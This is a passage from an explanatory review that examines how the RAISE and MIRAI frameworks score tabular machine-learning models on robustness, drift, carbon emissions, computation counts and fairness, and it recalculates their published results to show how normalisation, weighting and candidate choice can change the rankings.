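Attacks designed for images can break these rules. When run without limits on the intrusion data, HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1. Milder changes can also be easy to notice. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) found that records altered by FGSM visibly differed in distribution from the original census income data. *TabAttackBench* (2025) therefore grades attacks on both how often they succeed and how hard their changes are to notice.

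AURORA gives less weight to attacks that change inputs unrealistically. For the HopSkipJump attack without limits, this weighting reduced the share of changed predictions from 81.8% to 0.12%. When Silva and colleagues used only attacks without such limits, the model scored 83 on average and 73 in the worst case, because AURORA had discounted nearly every successful attack. They warn that users could mistake a poorly tested model for a robust one.

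A valid and plausible change may still be hard to make in practice. An applicant can easily overstate her income on a form, but she can't edit the debts a credit bureau has on file. A bank would learn more from an attack that changes only the fields applicants fill in themselves.

### Testing for drift

Drift is a change in the data over time. MIRAI tests for it with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two batches of values. In MIRAI, the values are the model's predictions. MMD uses a similarity function k that equals 1 for identical values and approaches 0 for distant ones:

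MMD² = average k within batch 1 + average k within batch 2 − 2 × average k between the batches

Suppose that last year half of the bank's applicants had a predicted repayment probability of 0.2 and half had 0.8, while this year everyone has 0.5. The average is 0.5 in both years, so comparing averages would miss the change. With k = exp(−(a − b)²/0.18), the average similarity is 0.57 within last year's batch, 1 within this year's, and 0.61 between the two. MMD² is then 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.35, whereas two identical batches would give 0. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the software can pool the two batches, split them at random many times, and count how often the value is at least as large.

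A drift test on predictions doesn't measure whether the model is still accurate, and a model that gave everyone the same prediction would always pass. If a recession brings in poorer applicants, a good model should predict more defaults, and the test will report drift. If the applicants look the same but more of them lose their jobs after borrowing, the model will make more errors, but its predictions won't change and the test will report no drift.

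MIRAI's robustness score is the average of its drift and attack scores. On German credit records, the transformer scored 0.77 for drift and 0.20 against the HopSkipJump attack, which gave it a robustness score of 0.49. A bank worried about fraud would need to see the attack score as well as the average.

### From electricity to carbon

The usual estimate of a model's carbon emissions multiplies three numbers:

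emissions in kg CO₂e = power in kilowatts × hours × kg CO₂e per kilowatt-hour

CO₂e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Suppose the bank trains a model for 10 hours on processors that draw 300 watts. Training then uses 0.3 kW × 10 h = 3 kWh. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) uses a figure of 0.38 kg of CO₂e per kWh for Germany. At that rate, training emits 3 × 0.38 = 1.14 kg of CO₂e.

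The last factor depends on the electricity grid. The "Lacoste score" in RAISE and MIRAI comes from *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019), which compared locations with emissions from 0.02 kg per kWh in Quebec to 0.82 kg where power came only from fossil fuels. At those rates, the bank's training run would emit between 0.06 kg and 2.46 kg. These factors go out of date as grids change. Lacoste, Luccioni and Schmidt state in the code repository of their emissions calculator, *Machine Learning's CO2 Impact*, that they no longer actively update the data.

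If all the candidates run on the same grid, carbon is energy multiplied by a constant, so *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) left carbon out of its results. MIRAI's printed formula multiplies power by the grid factor but omits the hours. Taken literally, it would give the same result for a minute of training as for a day at the same power.

The basic formula omits several costs:

- **Cooling and other overheads:** the average data centre uses 1.56 kWh for every 1 kWh of computing, according to Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence (2026), in *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning*. The bank's 3 kWh would become about 4.7 kWh.
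- **Manufacturing the hardware:** suppose making the processors emitted 150 kg and they last for 30,000 hours of use. Ten hours of training would account for 0.05 kg. That adds only about 4% to the German figure but nearly doubles the one for Quebec.
- **Water:** data centres may use water for cooling, and a carbon figure does not include it.

The evaluator must also decide whether to count only training or also inference, when the trained model makes predictions. Lacoste and colleagues' calculator covers training, but Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues cite an Amazon statement that inference can account for up to 90% of the cost of machine-learning computing. Suppose one model takes 3 kWh to train and 0.01 watt-hours per decision, and another takes 6 kWh to train and 0.002 watt-hours per decision. The first uses half as much energy in training, but after 375,000 decisions their totals are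 equal, and beyond that the first has used more. Pagliari and colleagues tracked both stages in their framework.

### How accurate are the energy estimates?

Some tools estimate energy use by assuming that a processor always draws its rated power. Others, such as CodeCarbon, read the processor's sensors while the program runs. Fischer checked both approaches by running 50 image and language models on a workstation connected to a plug-in energy meter. The estimates based on rated power ranged from 40% too low to 40% too high. CodeCarbon's estimates followed the pattern of actual use better but were consistently 20–30% too low. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026) explains that such software can't measure power-supply losses or the energy used by hardware cooling and peripheral devices.

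Sensor errors are smaller, at about 5% for Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026). But some components have no usable sensor. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) reports that CodeCarbon assumes 85 watts when it does not recognise a computer's main processor (CPU), while another tool, Eco2AI, assumes 100.

*The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (2026) argues that an underestimate of 20–30% leaves comparisons between models intact because it affects all of them. This holds for large differences but not for small ones. Suppose CodeCarbon reports 1.0 kWh for one model and 1.1 kWh for another. If the first figure is 30% too low and the second is 20% too low, the models really used 1.43 and 1.38 kWh, so the first used more energy than the second.

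Comparisons between different kinds of hardware are riskier still. When Fischer ran the image models on a CPU instead of a GPU, the errors were nearly always more than ten times as large. This matters for tabular models because an evaluator may well run a decision tree on a CPU and a transformer on a GPU. Fischer tested only one workstation and no tabular models, so the exact percentages may not apply to a bank.

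### Counting operations instead of energy

Evaluators can count a model's parameters and arithmetic operations instead of measuring power. Parameters are the numbers the model learns in training. FLOPs are floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. A MAC, or multiply-accumulate operation, is one multiplication and one addition. The bank's linear model has four parameters: three weights and the constant 20. Each prediction takes three multiplications and three additions, which is 3 MACs or 6 FLOPs.

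One MAC is about two FLOPs in other models too, and normalisation removes the factor of two, so the two counts are almost the same measurement. On German credit records, Nguyen and Do report normalised scores of 0.9978 (FLOPs) and 0.9972 (MACs) for the multilayer perceptron, and 0 on both for the transformer. RAISE and MIRAI each average four sustainability metrics, so the number of operations makes up half of the sustainability score.

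The counts are an imperfect substitute for energy. Cortes, Juiz and Bermejo (2026), in *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures*, trained seven image models on the same data, hardware and settings. FLOPs and energy had a correlation of 0.85, but there were large exceptions:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs per image (billions) | Training energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
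| ViT-B/32 | 88.2 | 8.7 | 0.83 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 28.6 | 8.9 | 2.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 33.7 | 3.03 |

ConvNeXt-Tiny used 3.1 times as much energy as ViT-B/32, although it has a third of the parameters and uses almost the same number of FLOPs. Cortes and colleagues attribute this to ConvNeXt-Tiny fetching a lot of data from memory for each calculation, so the processor draws power while it waits. They trained each model once, on one type of GPU, and newer hardware with faster memory might narrow the gap.

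Parameter counts may not reflect reductions in a model's computation and energy use. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues made an image model skip more pixels as it scanned its input. FLOPs, running time and energy use all fell, while the number of parameters stayed the same.

FLOPs are more useful for comparing versions of one design. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on image classifiers, FLOPs tracked energy use within a family of models but hardly at all between families. RAISE and MIRAI compare different families, for which FLOPs were least informative in that experiment. But none of these experiments used tabular data, and a very large difference in FLOPs probably still indicates a difference in energy use.

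### Compared with what?

Like the stability ratio for explanations, emissions have no upper limit, so the evaluator has to choose what level scores 0. The evaluator can divide each model's emissions by a fixed reference, or by those of the largest emitter in the candidate set (relative scaling), and then subtract the result from 1. MIRAI uses a fixed reference, the average Canadian's daily emissions in 2023. The Government of Nova Scotia puts the annual figure at 17.33 tonnes per person, or about 47.5 kg a day.

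Suppose the bank first compares models A, B and C, and then adds a much larger model D:

| Model | Emissions | Fixed reference | Relative, without D | Relative, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.14 kg | 0.976 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.57 kg | 0.988 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.114 kg | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| D | 11.4 kg | 0.760 | – | 0 |

Adding D raises A's relative score from 0 to 0.90, although A's emissions have not changed. When this score is averaged with those for other dimensions, the shift can change which model ranks first. Scores against a fixed reference don't depend on the other candidates, so they are comparable between evaluations. But a person's daily emissions are so large compared with those of A, B and C that all three score almost 1, and a tenfold difference between A and C nearly disappears. The reference also needs a date because the average changes over time. According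 to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Greenhouse gas emissions* (2026), it had fallen to 16.6 tonnes per person in 2024, or about 45 kg a day.

RAISE scales its sustainability metrics relative to the largest value across all its models and datasets. MIRAI's description suggests that it scores carbon against a fixed reference, but its results seem to be scaled relative to the largest emitter within each dataset. Its transformer scores exactly 0 for emissions on all three datasets, although one has 1,000 records and another has more than 100,000. A 300-watt machine on the German grid would have to run for more than 17 days to score 0 against the fixed reference. Relative scaling within each dataset would always give the largest emitter 0, so MIRAI probably applies it as a further step. On German credit records, a transformer therefore scores 0 for emissions in MIRAI and 0.97 in RAISE,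 where the transformer trained on the much larger diabetes dataset sets the maximum.

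## How do the measurements become a profile and then one score?

RAISE takes 21 measurements of a model, averages them into four dimension scores, and averages those into one Responsibility Score. Nguyen and Do presented it in Modena at PRIMA 2025, a conference on multi-agent systems. They published enough numbers for a reader to redo most of the arithmetic and check their conclusions.

### Three networks with nearly equal F1 scores

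Nguyen and Do compared three kinds of neural network. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) passes the data through plain layers of connected units. TabResNet adds shortcuts that let a layer's input skip that layer. The Feature Tokenizer Transformer, by far the largest of the three, turns each column of the table into a list of numbers and learns which columns to combine.

They trained each network on three tasks: predicting credit risk from the German Credit records, whether diabetes patients will return to hospital, and people's income bracket. The income dataset is named Census Income in the article's text but ACSIncome in its results table. These are different public datasets, so it isn't clear which one they used. For each task, they used 80% of the records for training and 20% for testing, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They ran every experiment five times.

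Unusually, all three networks were trained to a similar F1 score on each dataset. The scores differ by 0.003 on German Credit, 0.008 on the income data and 0.0005 on Diabetes. Without this matching, a more accurate model can do better on other dimensions simply by making fewer mistakes. A perfect predictor, for instance, has no gap in error rates. But a bank would normally tune each network as far as it could, and a comparison at similar F1 doesn't show how the networks would score then. The F1 scores vary much more in MIRAI, where Nguyen and colleagues report values from 0.691 to 0.752 for their six models on German Credit.

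### From 21 metrics to one number

RAISE first normalises every metric so that 1 is the best value. On German Credit, the MLP's false positive rates for men and women differed by 0.3333, so its score for that gap is 1 − 0.3333 = 0.6667. For parameter counts, RAISE divides by the largest count in the whole study and subtracts the result from 1. The German Credit transformer has 98% as many parameters as the largest network, so it scores 0.02.

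The next step is to average within each dimension. For explainability, the article prints one figure for each of the four families of tests, with two metrics in each family. These are the MLP's results on German Credit:

| Dimension | Normalised results | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | complexity 0.6697, faithfulness 0.3684, stability 0.2741, randomisation 0.8524 | 0.5412 |
| Fairness | gaps in accuracy 0.9802, precision 0.9544, true positive rate 1.0000, false positive rate 0.6667 | 0.9003 |
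| Sustainability | parameters 0.9513, FLOPs 0.9978, MACs 0.9972, carbon 0.9958 | 0.9855 |
| Robustness | accuracy gap under attack 0.9500, CLEVER 0.9965, loss sensitivity 0.7951 | 0.9139 |

RAISE gives each of its four dimensions a weight of 0.25, so the MLP's Responsibility Score is

(0.5412 + 0.9003 + 0.9855 + 0.9139) / 4 = 0.8352

The same calculation for the other two networks gives 0.7461 and 0.6402:

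| German Credit | Explainability | Fairness | Sustainability | Robustness | Responsibility Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.5412 | 0.9003 | 0.9855 | 0.9139 | 0.8352 |
| TabResNet | 0.5024 | 0.8996 | 0.9689 | 0.6133 | 0.7461 |
| Transformer | 0.5562 | 0.9399 | 0.2480 | 0.8168 | 0.6402 |

The four dimensions have equal weight in the Responsibility Score, so a metric counts for less when its dimension contains more metrics. Each of the three robustness metrics makes up a twelfth of the score, each of the four sustainability metrics a sixteenth, and each of the eight explainability metrics a thirty-second. Adding a ninth explainability metric would reduce the weight of the other eight but would not change the weight of the robustness metrics.

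The unequal weights visibly affect the German Credit scores. The MLP leads TabResNet by 0.089. About three quarters of that lead (0.066) comes from loss sensitivity, one of the 21 metrics, where the MLP scored 0.7951 and TabResNet scored 0. The transformer trails the MLP by 0.195, of which 0.184 comes from sustainability.

### Two fairness metrics that don't count

The fairness row for the MLP lists four metrics, but RAISE has six fairness metrics. The other two are demographic parity, at 0.8929, and equalised odds, at 0.6667. The average of all six is 0.860, but the printed score is 0.9003, which is the average of the first four only. The same is true of all nine combinations of network and dataset. So only 19 of the 21 metrics affect the Responsibility Score. The two omitted metrics are the formal fairness criteria that Nguyen and Do single out in their description of the method. The article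 gives no reason for leaving them out.

MIRAI averages all six fairness gaps. On German Credit, its MLP has gaps of 0.019, 0.016, 0.100, 0.200, 0.148 and 0.200. Their average is 0.1138, and 1 − 0.1138 gives the printed score of 0.8862. The larger error-rate gap therefore counts twice in MIRAI but only once in RAISE. A note on MIRAI's tables wrongly says that the fairness gaps have already been subtracted from 1. The tables print the raw gaps, so a reader who trusts the note will mistake a tiny gap of 0.019 for a very poor score.

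Including all six metrics changes RAISE's fairness scores as follows:

| Fairness score, as printed → with all six metrics | MLP | TabResNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.900 → 0.860 | 0.900 → 0.904 | 0.940 → 0.946 |
| ACSIncome | 0.926 → 0.919 | 0.931 → 0.915 | 0.927 → 0.909 |
| Diabetes | 0.977 → 0.983 | 0.964 → 0.972 | 0.923 → 0.942 |

The Responsibility Scores keep the same order on every dataset, but the fairness order changes. On ACSIncome, the MLP moves from the least fair network to the fairest, although the differences are small in both cases.

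### Does an explainability average describe anything?

On German Credit, TabResNet does better than the MLP on complexity, faithfulness and stability, but its explainability score is lower (0.5024 against 0.5412). Its result on the randomisation tests is so much worse (0.5328 against 0.8524) that it outweighs the advantage in the other three families.

An average is easiest to interpret when its parts rise and fall together. *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025), which deals with scoring synthetic data on many metrics at once, suggests Cronbach's α as a rough check:

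α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the k metrics / variance of their total)

Metrics that move together give an α near 1, and 0.70 is a common rule of thumb for an acceptable value. For RAISE's four explainability families across its nine results, α is about −0.8. It is negative because some families tend to move in opposite directions, such as faithfulness and stability, which have a correlation of −0.72. Nine results from three datasets are very few, and much of the pattern may reflect the datasets rather than the networks. A bank could also average the four families because it cares about each of them. The average would then reflect the bank's priorities, and a model that scores 0.55 would not necessarily have more of a single underlying property than one that scores 0.50.

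### Do the results support the summary?

Nguyen and Do sum up each network in a phrase. The transformer excelled in explainability and fairness at a very high environmental cost, the MLP was robust and sustainable, and TabResNet offered a balanced profile. The other two datasets give a more mixed picture:

| | Explainability | Fairness | Sustainability | Robustness | Responsibility Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
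| **ACSIncome** | | | | | |
| MLP | 0.4620 | 0.9264 | 0.9899 | 0.9898 | 0.8420 |
| TabResNet | 0.5730 | 0.9311 | 0.9766 | 0.9895 | 0.8676 |
| Transformer | 0.4799 | 0.9271 | 0.4575 | 0.9858 | 0.7126 |
| **Diabetes** | | | | | |
| MLP | 0.5594 | 0.9770 | 0.9833 | 0.9988 | 0.8796 |
| TabResNet | 0.5589 | 0.9636 | 0.9677 | 0.9960 | 0.8716 |
| Transformer | 0.5666 | 0.9231 | 0.0071 | 0.9921 | 0.6222 |

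The description of the MLP matches the results. The model has the highest sustainability and robustness scores on all three datasets, although its robustness lead over TabResNet on ACSIncome is only 0.0003.

The description of the transformer is accurate only for German Credit. On ACSIncome, TabResNet scores higher than the transformer on both explainability and fairness. On Diabetes, the transformer leads in explainability by 0.007 but has the lowest fairness score, mainly because its precision differs by 0.23 between men and women. The other three gaps that count toward the score are all below 0.04. Averaged over the three datasets, the transformer's published fairness score is the lowest of the three networks. If the score used all six metrics, the transformer's average would be the highest by 0.002, but only because of German Credit. On the two larger datasets, it would still come last.

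In MIRAI, Nguyen and colleagues trained the same three kinds of network again. The transformer was the fairest on German Credit and Census Income. On Diabetes it was again the least fair, and again because of precision, this time with a gap of 0.50. Its earlier advantage in explainability did not reappear. On that measure it scored lowest of the three networks on every dataset, and TabResNet scored highest. The two studies don't use exactly the same set-up, but an advantage that came from the architecture itself should have appeared in both.

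TabResNet's results are hard to reconcile with Nguyen and Do's description of it as a "reliable middle ground". It comes last on three of the four dimensions on German Credit, and its Responsibility Score varies more across the datasets than either of the other models' scores, from 0.7461 to 0.8716. However, it has the highest total on ACSIncome.

Nguyen and Do also conclude that no single model is superior on every dimension, which is true on each dataset. But one model can still beat another on all four dimensions, as the MLP beats TabResNet on Diabetes. A hospital choosing between those two on these scores alone would have no reason to take TabResNet. The MLP also beats TabResNet on all four dimensions in the printed German Credit scores, but TabResNet overtakes it in fairness when all six fairness metrics are included.

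Many of these comparisons rest on differences too small to trust. On German Credit, the MLP leads TabResNet in fairness by 0.0007. The test set has only 200 people, and a false positive rate uses only some of them, so changing a few decisions could move the gap by several hundredths. The five runs could have shown how much the scores vary by chance, but the article reports no standard deviations. The fairness figures may not even be averages over those runs, because the MLP's gap in true positive rates on German Credit is exactly 0, and an average of absolute gaps is 0 only if every gap is 0.

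### The profile comes first in RAISE

Nguyen and Do offer the Responsibility Score as a high-level summary and call the profile "the more informative and actionable tool". They think the purpose of an evaluation is to choose the model whose trade-offs suit the particular use and to record why. A hospital that runs a small model on an ordinary computer might decide that the transformer's sustainability score hardly matters, but it could not tell from the total of 0.6402 on German Credit that sustainability was the main problem.

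Their next framework, MIRAI, gives the total score a larger role. The user names the candidate intended for deployment as the Target Model, and the software compares and ranks the candidates relative to it. Nguyen and colleagues describe the result as a compact basis for selecting models. They still publish every dimension score, but their main finding is that the model with the best F1 score often does not rank first by total score.

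### Drawing a profile

A radar chart shows each dimension as an axis running outward from a common centre. The evaluator marks the model's score on each axis and joins the marks into a polygon. The polygon's area depends partly on the order of the axes, so a larger polygon doesn't necessarily indicate a better model.

With four axes, each pair of neighbouring scores forms a right-angled triangle with the centre. If the scores are a, b, c and d in order around the chart, the four triangles add up to

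area = (ab + bc + cd + da) / 2 = (a + c)(b + d) / 2

Suppose one model scores 1 for explainability and fairness but 0.2 for robustness and sustainability, while another scores 0.5 for everything.

| | Average score | Area with explainability next to fairness | Area with explainability opposite fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven model | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Even model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The uneven model has the larger polygon in one chart and the smaller polygon in the other. Feldman (2013) warned of this kind of reversal in *Filled Radar Charts Should not be Used to Compare Social Indicators*. For RAISE's transformer on German Credit, the area ranges from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the order of the dimensions. The MLP's area is about 1.37 or 1.38 in every order, because only one of its scores is low, so its polygon is always larger than the transformer's.

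Area also exaggerates differences. A model that scores 0.5 on every dimension fills a quarter of the chart, not half of it.

Some evaluators nevertheless use the area as a score. *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2025) rates medical-imaging systems by how good a range of compromises each one offers between diagnostic performance and fairness. It plots five indicators of that range on a radar chart and reports the polygon's area as a share of the largest possible area. In one of the paper's simulations, two systems score 0.27 and 0.21. If we swap two neighbouring axes (the number of efficient compromises and their share of all compromises), the scores become 0.34 and 0.30, so the gap narrows even though neither system has changed.

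The origami plot removes this dependence on order. Lu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *OrigamiPlot*, provide software for drawing it. Between each pair of neighbouring axes, the plot adds a helper axis with a point at a fixed distance h from the centre. The outline runs from a score to a helper point to the next score, which makes a star. Each score now borders only on helper points, so its contribution to the area no longer depends on the other scores. With four dimensions,

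area = 0.71 × h × (a + b + c + d)

This area is the sum of the scores multiplied by a constant, so it ranks models exactly as the plain average does and offsets bad scores with good ones in the same way. *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* points out that the outline still changes with the order of the axes. By default, the software sets h to half of the lowest score in the data. For RAISE's Diabetes results, that would be half of 0.0071, and the stars would shrink to almost invisible spikes.

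People also find radar charts hard to use. *Off the Radar* (Albo, Lanir and colleagues, 2016) reports a controlled experiment comparing them with two other circular designs, including the flower-shaped chart of the OECD's Better Life Index. The radar chart was the least effective and least liked of the three. The experiment tested only circular charts, so it gives no direct evidence about simpler charts.

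*Beyond the Trade-off Curve* compares several charts that aren't circular. A heatmap is a table whose cells are coloured by score. It is compact, but readers judge shades less accurately than positions, and a few extreme values can make the remaining cells look alike. A parallel coordinate plot places the axes side by side and draws each model as a line across them. A fairly flat line means a balanced model, but the pattern depends on the order of the axes, and many lines are hard to tell apart. A dot plot marks each score as a point on a common scale. It can also show the spread over repeated runs, which would have suited RAISE's five repetitions.

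Even a dot plot can mislead if the evaluator stretches the scale. For its heatmaps and dot plots, *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* uses min–max scaling, which turns the lowest value on each metric into 0 and the highest into 1. This scaling would turn RAISE's explainability scores on Diabetes from 0.5589, 0.5594 and 0.5666 into 0, 0.06 and 1. The chart would show the transformer far from the other two networks, although all three scores are within 0.01 of each other.

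## What can an averaged score hide?

An averaged score can hide which measurement decided the ranking, which other models were in the comparison, and whether the top-ranked model is useful. MIRAI's published tables are detailed enough to show all three. Nguyen and colleagues presented MIRAI at the Canadian Conference on Artificial Intelligence in May 2026. They compared a decision tree, XGBoost (which adds up the outputs of many small trees), a support vector machine (SVM) and the three kinds of neural network from RAISE. The tasks were again hospital readmission, credit risk and income.

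MIRAI measures privacy, the dimension missing from RAISE, with two metrics. One tests whether an attacker can tell that a person's record was in the training data. The other, SHAPr, uses Shapley values to estimate how much the model has memorised individual records. With the default weight of 0.2 for each dimension, the published totals are:

| | Decision tree | XGBoost | SVM | MLP | TabResNet | Transformer |
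|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.7635 | 0.7763 | 0.7724 | 0.7776 | 0.7607 | 0.5636 |
| German Credit | 0.7282 | 0.7086 | 0.7377 | 0.7422 | 0.6540 | 0.4815 |
| Census Income | 0.6925 | 0.6890 | 0.7209 | 0.7189 | 0.6881 | 0.5698 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the MLP and the SVM offer the best balance, and that simpler models can suit regulated settings better than complex ones. TabResNet has the highest F1 score on German Credit (0.752) but ranks fifth by total score, and XGBoost has the highest F1 score on Census Income (0.863) but ranks fourth. On Diabetes, the MLP ranks first by both F1 and total score.

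Anyone can recalculate these totals under different assumptions. The recalculated figures below, including those in tables labelled "recalculated", do not appear in the MIRAI or RAISE papers. XGBoost's five dimension scores on Diabetes average 0.7775, not the published 0.7763, so the MLP's lead on that dataset is only 0.0001. The other totals match their dimension scores to within 0.001.

### The dimension with the widest range

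On Census Income, the transformer has the highest fairness score and the highest robustness score of the six models, and it comes last. The reason is its sustainability score of 0. Equal weights don't give the dimensions equal influence, because a dimension can separate the models only as far as their scores on it differ:

| Census Income | Lowest score | Highest score | Largest effect on the total (range × 0.2, recalculated) |
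|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.427 | 0.525 | 0.020 |
| Fairness | 0.901 | 0.939 | 0.008 |
| Sustainability | 0.000 | 0.999 | 0.200 |
| Robustness | 0.509 | 0.861 | 0.070 |
| Privacy | 0.517 | 0.617 | 0.020 |

Fairness nominally makes up a fifth of the total score, but the gap between the fairest and the least fair model changes that score by less than 0.01. Sustainability can change it by 27 times as much.

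The weights in an averaged score may not match how much each component influences the result, a problem statisticians know from country indices and university league tables. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the others and the three are unrelated, publications account for 78% of the variation in the dean's index. They also examined six real indices, including the Human Development Index, and found that the stated weights hardly ever matched the actual influence. In many cases, no set of positive weights could have given the components their stated importance.

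Leaving sustainability out and averaging the other four dimensions gives these totals:

| Recalculated without sustainability | Decision tree | XGBoost | SVM | MLP | TabResNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.707 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.704 |
| German Credit | 0.660 | 0.636 | 0.673 | 0.678 | 0.595 | 0.602 |
| Census Income | 0.616 | 0.612 | 0.656 | 0.648 | 0.639 | 0.713 |

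The transformer moves from last to first on Census Income, and TabResNet moves from fifth to first on Diabetes. The MLP still leads on German Credit.

Sustainability doesn't have to disappear completely for the transformer to win on Census Income. If its weight is w and the other four dimensions share the rest equally, the transformer and the SVM tie when

0.7126 × (1 − w) = 0.6559 × (1 − w) + 0.9779 × w

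which gives w = 0.055. The transformer ranks first whenever sustainability has a weight below about 5.5%, and a bank that cares little about computing costs could reasonably choose such a weight.

The transformer's first place on Census Income is fragile too, because it depends on one robustness metric. The transformer scored 0.928 against the HopSkipJump attack, and no other model scored above 0.43. If it had only matched the next-best model on that metric, its four-dimension average would have been 0.650, just behind the SVM. The same kind of network scored only 0.20 against that attack on German Credit. The paper doesn't explain the high score on Census Income, so a bank would want to repeat the test before relying on it.

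Part of the difference in range comes from normalisation. A fairness score reaches 0 only if the gaps between men and women are as large as possible, whereas a sustainability score seems to reach 0 whenever a model uses the most resources of the six. If MIRAI scaled fairness the same way, XGBoost would score 0 on Census Income, although its average gap is only 0.099, and the MLP would overtake the SVM, 0.567 to 0.559.

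### Adding or removing one candidate

The MIRAI paper doesn't state how it scales parameters, FLOPs and MACs. The transformer scores exactly 0 on these and on carbon emissions in every dataset, so MIRAI probably divides all four metrics by the largest value within the dataset. Min–max scaling would also give the model with the highest value a 0, but it would give the model with the lowest value exactly 1, and no model scores 1 for parameters or emissions.

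If MIRAI does scale this way, a model's total depends on its competitors. Suppose Nguyen and colleagues had added a seventh model that was a hundred times as resource-intensive as the transformer on every sustainability metric. The transformer's sustainability score on Census Income would rise from 0 to 0.99 and its total from 0.570 to 0.768, ahead of the SVM at 0.725, although nothing about the transformer had changed. The new model would only need to be more than about 4.3 times as resource-intensive for the transformer to pass the SVM.

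Removing a candidate can also change the winner. Without the transformer, TabResNet becomes the most expensive model and scores 0 for sustainability. The SVM's costs now look larger because the comparison is with TabResNet's:

| Census Income, recalculated | Sustainability with transformer | Sustainability without it | Total with transformer | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.978 | 0.818 | 0.720 | 0.688 |
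| MLP | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.718 | 0.717 |
| TabResNet | 0.886 | 0 | 0.688 | 0.511 |

The SVM drops from first place to about level with the two tree models. A bank that had already ruled out the transformer would therefore pick the SVM if it left the transformer in the comparison, but the MLP if it removed the transformer.

MIRAI lacks a property here that economists who study voting call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the order of A and B should not depend on whether C is on the list. Averaging ranks instead of scores doesn't restore it. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) tested rank averaging in *Beyond Arrow* using HELM MMLU, a benchmark that records the accuracy and efficiency of language models on 57 school and university subjects. For each subject, they ranked 15 models on accuracy, response time and answer length, averaged the three ranks, and then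 added one more model.

For world history, the added model was Llama-2, the least accurate of the group. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered only Claude 3 Opus's speed ranking, by one place. Claude 3 Opus fell from third overall to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. They searched for models that would cause a reversal when added, so a randomly chosen model would cause one less often.

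A fixed reference would prevent the reversals in MIRAI but make the differences between small models harder to see. Nguyen and Do list better normalisation across datasets as future work for RAISE.

### Counting computation several times

Three of the four sustainability metrics in RAISE and MIRAI measure the model's size or how much arithmetic it does. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide from the OECD and the European Commission, calls this kind of overlap double counting, because something measured by two indicators gets the weight of both.

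The effect can be large even when every score has the same variance. In another version of the dean's example, teaching and administrative work have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are unrelated to either. The squared correlation with the index is 0.66 for teaching and only 0.23 for publications. By this measure, publications count for about a third as much as teaching, despite equal weights.

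RAISE's German Credit results show how much the choice of metrics matters for the transformer:

| Responsibility Score on German Credit, recalculated except for the first row | MLP | TabResNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sustainability metrics, as published | 0.835 | 0.746 | 0.640 |
| FLOPs and MACs merged into one metric | 0.834 | 0.744 | 0.661 |
| Carbon only, scaled as in RAISE | 0.838 | 0.751 | 0.821 |
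| Carbon only, scaled within German Credit | 0.801 | 0.652 | 0.578 |

Merging FLOPs and MACs removes the clearest duplicate but raises the transformer's score by only 0.02. Using carbon alone raises it by 0.18, which puts the transformer second, close to the MLP. But that result depends on RAISE scaling carbon across datasets. Within German Credit, the transformer emits the most, about seven times as much as the MLP, and scaling carbon within that dataset would put the transformer last again.

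Carbon alone is not clearly the right measure either. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that no single measure of efficiency is sufficient. Their examples include language models whose parameter count is a poor guide to how much arithmetic they do. The Universal Transformer has few parameters but still does a lot of arithmetic, because it reuses them at every layer. The Switch Transformer has a huge number of parameters but uses only some of them for each input.

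A hospital with an old computer may care about a model's number of parameters, because it helps determine whether the model fits in memory. FLOPs and MACs have no such separate uses. The handbook advises against treating every high correlation as double counting. It gives the example of the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website, which had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003 but may still represent different aspects of innovation. An evaluator has to decide what each metric is for before dropping one.

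### Fair predictions that find nobody

On the Diabetes dataset, XGBoost scores 0.9993 for fairness, the highest in the MIRAI paper. It probably scored this high by predicting that no patient would return to hospital.

The class shares in the data show the problem. Fairlearn's *Diabetes 130-Hospitals Dataset* describes the default task as predicting whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. OpenML's *Diabetes-130-Hospitals_(Fairlearn)* (2022) counts 101,766 hospital stays, of which 90,409, or 88.84%, did not lead to a readmission in that time. MIRAI lists 101,763 stays, probably because Nguyen and colleagues dropped three records with no valid gender.

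A rule that always predicts "not readmitted" would therefore have an accuracy of 0.888. Its F1 score takes one more step. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of a class that the model finds:

F1 for "not readmitted" = 2 × 0.8884 × 1 / (0.8884 + 1) = 0.941

F1 for "readmitted" = 0, because the rule never predicts it

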